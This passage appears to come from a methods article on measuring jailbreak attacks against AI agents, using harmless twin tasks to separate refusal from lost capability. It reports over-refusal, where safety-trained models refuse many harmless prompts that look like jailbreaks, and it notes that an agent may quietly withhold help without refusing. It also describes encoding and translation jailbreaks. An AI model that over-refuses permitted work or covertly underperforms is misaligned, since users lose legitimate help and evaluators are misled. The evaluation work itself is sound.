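With equal baselines of 0.80, both methods predict 0.56, so matching the difficulty removes the need to choose between them. Sets with equal averages may still differ in how their scores are distributed. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* proves that the choice of scale matters unless a parallel trends condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes. A set in which an agent half-completes every task therefore isn't a good match for one in which it completes half the tasks and fails the rest.

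Evaluators can check the match by running a helpful-only model on both sets without the attack and comparing its scores pair by pair. A model that rarely refuses is a rougher substitute. In AgentHarm, Mistral Large 2 did better on the harmful tasks than on their harmless counterparts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on the harmful tasks, so a correction based on one model may not suit another. Evaluators should drop or rewrite badly matched pairs before seeing any results under the attack. Otherwise, they could end up choosing the pairs that support the conclusion they expect.

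### Larger losses on harder tasks

The attack could do more damage on one set than on the other, even if a willing agent would score the same on both without it. Harmful tasks might involve more steps or more reasoning than their twins. If the attack would lower a willing C's score on the harmful tasks by 50% instead of 30%, that score would be 0.40, and unwillingness would account for only 0.12 of C's shortfall.

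Zhu and colleagues found that capability losses tended to be larger on questions that need more reasoning, but Nikolić and colleagues found no increase as maths problems got harder. An evaluator therefore can't assume either pattern for a new set of tasks.

The evaluator can check whether the jailbreak tax is higher on longer tasks by grouping the harmless tasks by number of steps and calculating the tax for each group. If it is, each harmful task should be compared with harmless tasks of similar length. Testing a helpful-only model under the same attack is a better check because it measures the damage on the harmful tasks directly, although the safety-trained version could react differently to the same prompt.

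### Harmless requests in jailbreak wording

The comparison also assumes that the attack doesn't make a model refuse harmless tasks. The small models in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* often refused them. Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones with matching themes, first in plain text and then encoded. The table gives the refusal rates.

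| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

The four models look almost equally safe on encoded harmful requests. But Llama refused encoded harmless requests just as often, so its encoded results give no evidence that it could tell the two kinds apart. Qwen still refused encoded harmful requests three times as often as harmless ones.

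The researchers call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap. Under the encoding, Llama's harm gap shrank by 82 percentage points (confidence interval 74 to 90), Tülu's by 34 and Qwen's by 20. Mistral's shrank by 9 points, which could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues then put the plain requests into the template that normally surrounds the encoded text. For two of the models, the template was the main cause of the smaller harm gap, and for a third it was the encoding. An evaluator who tests only the complete attack can't tell which part affects a model.

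A refusal can also come from lost ability. Under a second encoding, Mistral refused every request of both kinds because it couldn't read any of them. Asking the model to restate the request in plain language would expose this. The grader's instructions can also help. Those for AgentHarm's refusal judge, for example, exclude messages in which an agent stops because of technical problems or incomplete information from its tools.

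Safety training can make models refuse more harmless prompts that are worded like jailbreaks. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, started with a version of Llama 3 8B that refused 4.5% of plain harmless prompts and 20% to 22% of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks. The two sets contained different prompts, so content may explain part of the gap. After further training on attack prompts alone, the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, but the model refused 74% to 84% of the harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks. For a smaller model, that refusal rate reached 90% to 94%.

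Gupta and colleagues added harmless prompts with jailbreak wording to the training data. In tests, the resulting 8B model refused 30% to 51% of these harmless prompts, and jailbreaks succeeded 5% to 8% of the time. Much of the first version's apparent safety had come from refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak.

In the four-way comparison, this behaviour can look like damage. Suppose agent A refused 65% of the harmless tasks under the attack, the same share as it refuses of the harmful ones. It would score 0.28 on both sets, as B does, even though it performed as well as before on the tasks it accepted. The evaluator therefore needs to count refusals on the harmless tasks under the attack and report the non-refusal score separately.

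Such refusals stop that particular attack, but they are poor evidence that the model recognises harm, and a jailbreak with different wording might not trigger them. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that under their jailbreak, Claude 3 Haiku's harm score fell from 11.1% to 6.6% as its refusal rate rose from 83.7% to 90.5%. The model may have become more sensitive to harm, or the template itself may have triggered the extra refusals. Only the missing harmless runs could distinguish the two explanations.

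### Scores with no room to move

If the harmless tasks are all easy for an agent, it might score 1.00 on them with and without the attack, even if the attack has weakened it. The damage would appear only on tasks nearer the limit of its ability. If the harmful tasks are harder, the evaluator would mistake lost ability for refusal.

At the other extreme, an attack might leave an agent with a score of 0.02 on harmless tasks. A harm score of 0.02 or even zero would then be almost no evidence about the agent's values, because a completely willing agent would have scored no higher.

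Refusal rates can also be hard to interpret. The four models refused nearly all the encoded harmful requests, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the encoding had made the models treat all requests alike or had only raised already high refusal rates towards 100%.

Tasks should therefore range from easy to hard, with most scores well away from 0 and 1 before the attack. If performance under the attack is still close to 0, an evaluator can test easier subtasks, such as finding one address or sending one message. These may show whether the agent can still do anything and which parts it declines.

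### The tasks a model accepts

AgentHarm's results showed that an attack can change which tasks a model accepts. Because of this selection bias, a change in the model's non-refusal score may not reflect a change in its ability.

Suppose an agent scores 0.95 on 50 easy tasks and 0.65 on 50 hard ones. Without an attack, it accepts only 20 tasks, all of them easy, so its non-refusal score is 0.95. Under an attack that does no damage, it accepts all 100 and scores 0.80. The agent seems to have lost 16% of its ability, but the score fell only because it now includes the hard tasks.

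Selective refusal can also hide damage. If a different attack lowered the agent's score on easy tasks from 0.95 to 0.80, and the agent accepted only the easy tasks, its non-refusal score would be 0.80, the same as its normal average over all 100 tasks.

Under the jailbreak on AgentHarm's private tasks, Claude 3 Opus's non-refusal score rose from 30.8% to 73.6%, while Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 40.7% to 26.3%. Selection may also explain these changes.

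The calculation for agents A, B and C avoids this problem because it averages scores over all the tasks, including the refused ones, so it requires no assumption about which tasks an agent accepts.

The fairest way to interpret a non-refusal score is to compare the agent's scores on the harmful tasks it accepted with its scores on those tasks' own twins under the same attack. Agent A accepted 35 of 100 harmful tasks, so the comparison uses the twins of those 35. If A does equally well on both, its work on the accepted tasks is sound. This doesn't show how well it would have done on the 65 tasks it refused. If it had accepted them too, its total score could have been anything from 0.28 to 0.93. The twins of the refused tasks help narrow that range, and if A scores 0.80 on them as well, 0.80 is a reasonable estimate for the whole set.

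### Noise in small test sets

Suppose C's results come from 100 independent pass-or-fail tasks of each kind. The 95% confidence intervals are then about 0.15 to 0.41 for the estimate of its unwillingness (0.56 − 0.28 = 0.28) and about 0.12 to 0.36 for the estimate of damage (0.24). Both causes are clearly present, but there are too few tasks to tell which is larger.

Zhu and colleagues ran 30 tasks under each condition in their agent experiment. With that many tasks, the intervals would widen to about 0.04–0.52 for unwillingness and 0.01–0.47 for damage. Estimating unwillingness to within 0.05 would take nearly 700 tasks of each kind.

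Pairing can reduce noise because, if an agent tends to succeed or fail on both members of a pair, much of the variation cancels out when the evaluator compares them. To measure the remaining uncertainty, the evaluator can repeatedly draw a random sample of pairs from the results, allowing repeats, recalculate the estimate for each sample, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

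Some models' scores also vary more from run to run than others'. When Andriushchenko and colleagues let the agents' outputs vary at random, Mistral Large 2's average score had a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for GPT-4o. Running each task once could therefore give badly misleading results for Mistral Large 2, even if it could be enough for GPT-4o.

Comparing several models takes particular care because some will differ by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated four identical models answering 100 plain harmful requests each, and the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates was typically 8 points. The real models had a gap of 57 points on those requests, far more than chance would produce. On the encoded requests, their gap was 8 points, only just larger than the simulation for that condition produced.

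### The same grader and the same number of attempts

All four scores must come from the same measuring procedure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. Translating the requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when scored by a model that followed the StrongREJECT criteria. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, which neither refused it nor helped with it. The model had probably misunderstood the task, and the phrase search counted this loss of ability as a successful jailbreak.

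Harmless tasks can reveal that a grader is unreliable. The automatic judge that Zhang and colleagues first used reported a successful jailbreak in 61% to 70% of the answers to harmless requests with no attack. They stopped using its success rates and reported refusals instead.

The number of attempts matters as much. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 90 attempts succeed at least once about 60% of the time. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers to plain requests, according to the grader with the StrongREJECT criteria. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, still without a jailbreak, the same grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An evaluator who allowed many attempts with the jailbreak but only one without it could mistake the effect of repeated attempts for the effect of the jailbreak.

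Keeping the best of ten prompting strategies, as Zhu and colleagues did, also selects partly for luck. If all ten are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.08 too high on average. The error is smaller when all ten are tested on the same questions, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together. Evaluators can remove this error by choosing the strategy on one half of the tasks and reporting its score on the other half.

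### From results to readings

The conclusions in the table hold only if the tasks are well matched, the attempts are equal and the test is large enough to distinguish real differences from chance.

| Harmless tasks, no attack | Harmless tasks, under attack | Harmful tasks, under attack | Warranted reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low, many refusals | The model refused because of the harm, and its refusals held against this attack |
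| High | High | Low, few refusals | The model probably withheld help without openly refusing |
| High | Low, few refusals | Equally low | The attack damaged the model's ability, and the score is no evidence of surviving values |
| High | Lower | Lower still | Both causes contributed |
| High | Low, many refusals | Low, many refusals | The model reacted to the attack's wording or couldn't read the request |
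| High | Near zero | Near zero | The model was too impaired for the test to say anything about its values |
| Low | Low | Low | The model was too weak for these tasks even without the attack |
| High | High | High | Neither refusals nor lost ability gave much protection |

An agent may also score low on both harmful and harmless injected goals because it kept working on the user's task, so the evaluator should check how often it attempted the injected goals before concluding that it lost ability.

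A published harm score should come with the refusal rate and the non-refusal score for each of the four conditions, so that readers can see whether refusals of harmless tasks distort the comparison. It should also include confidence intervals, the number of attempts, and the strongest prompting strategy tried. The same strategies should be available for harmful and harmless tasks. If an evaluator can add only one thing to an ordinary harm test, it should be the benign control.

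Under the attack, agent C scored 0.28 on 100 harmful tasks (95% interval 0.19 to 0.37) and 0.56 on their harmless twins (0.46 to 0.66). Without the attack, it scored 0.80 on the twins (0.72 to 0.88). If C had been willing to do the harmful tasks under the attack, we would expect it to score about 0.56 on them.
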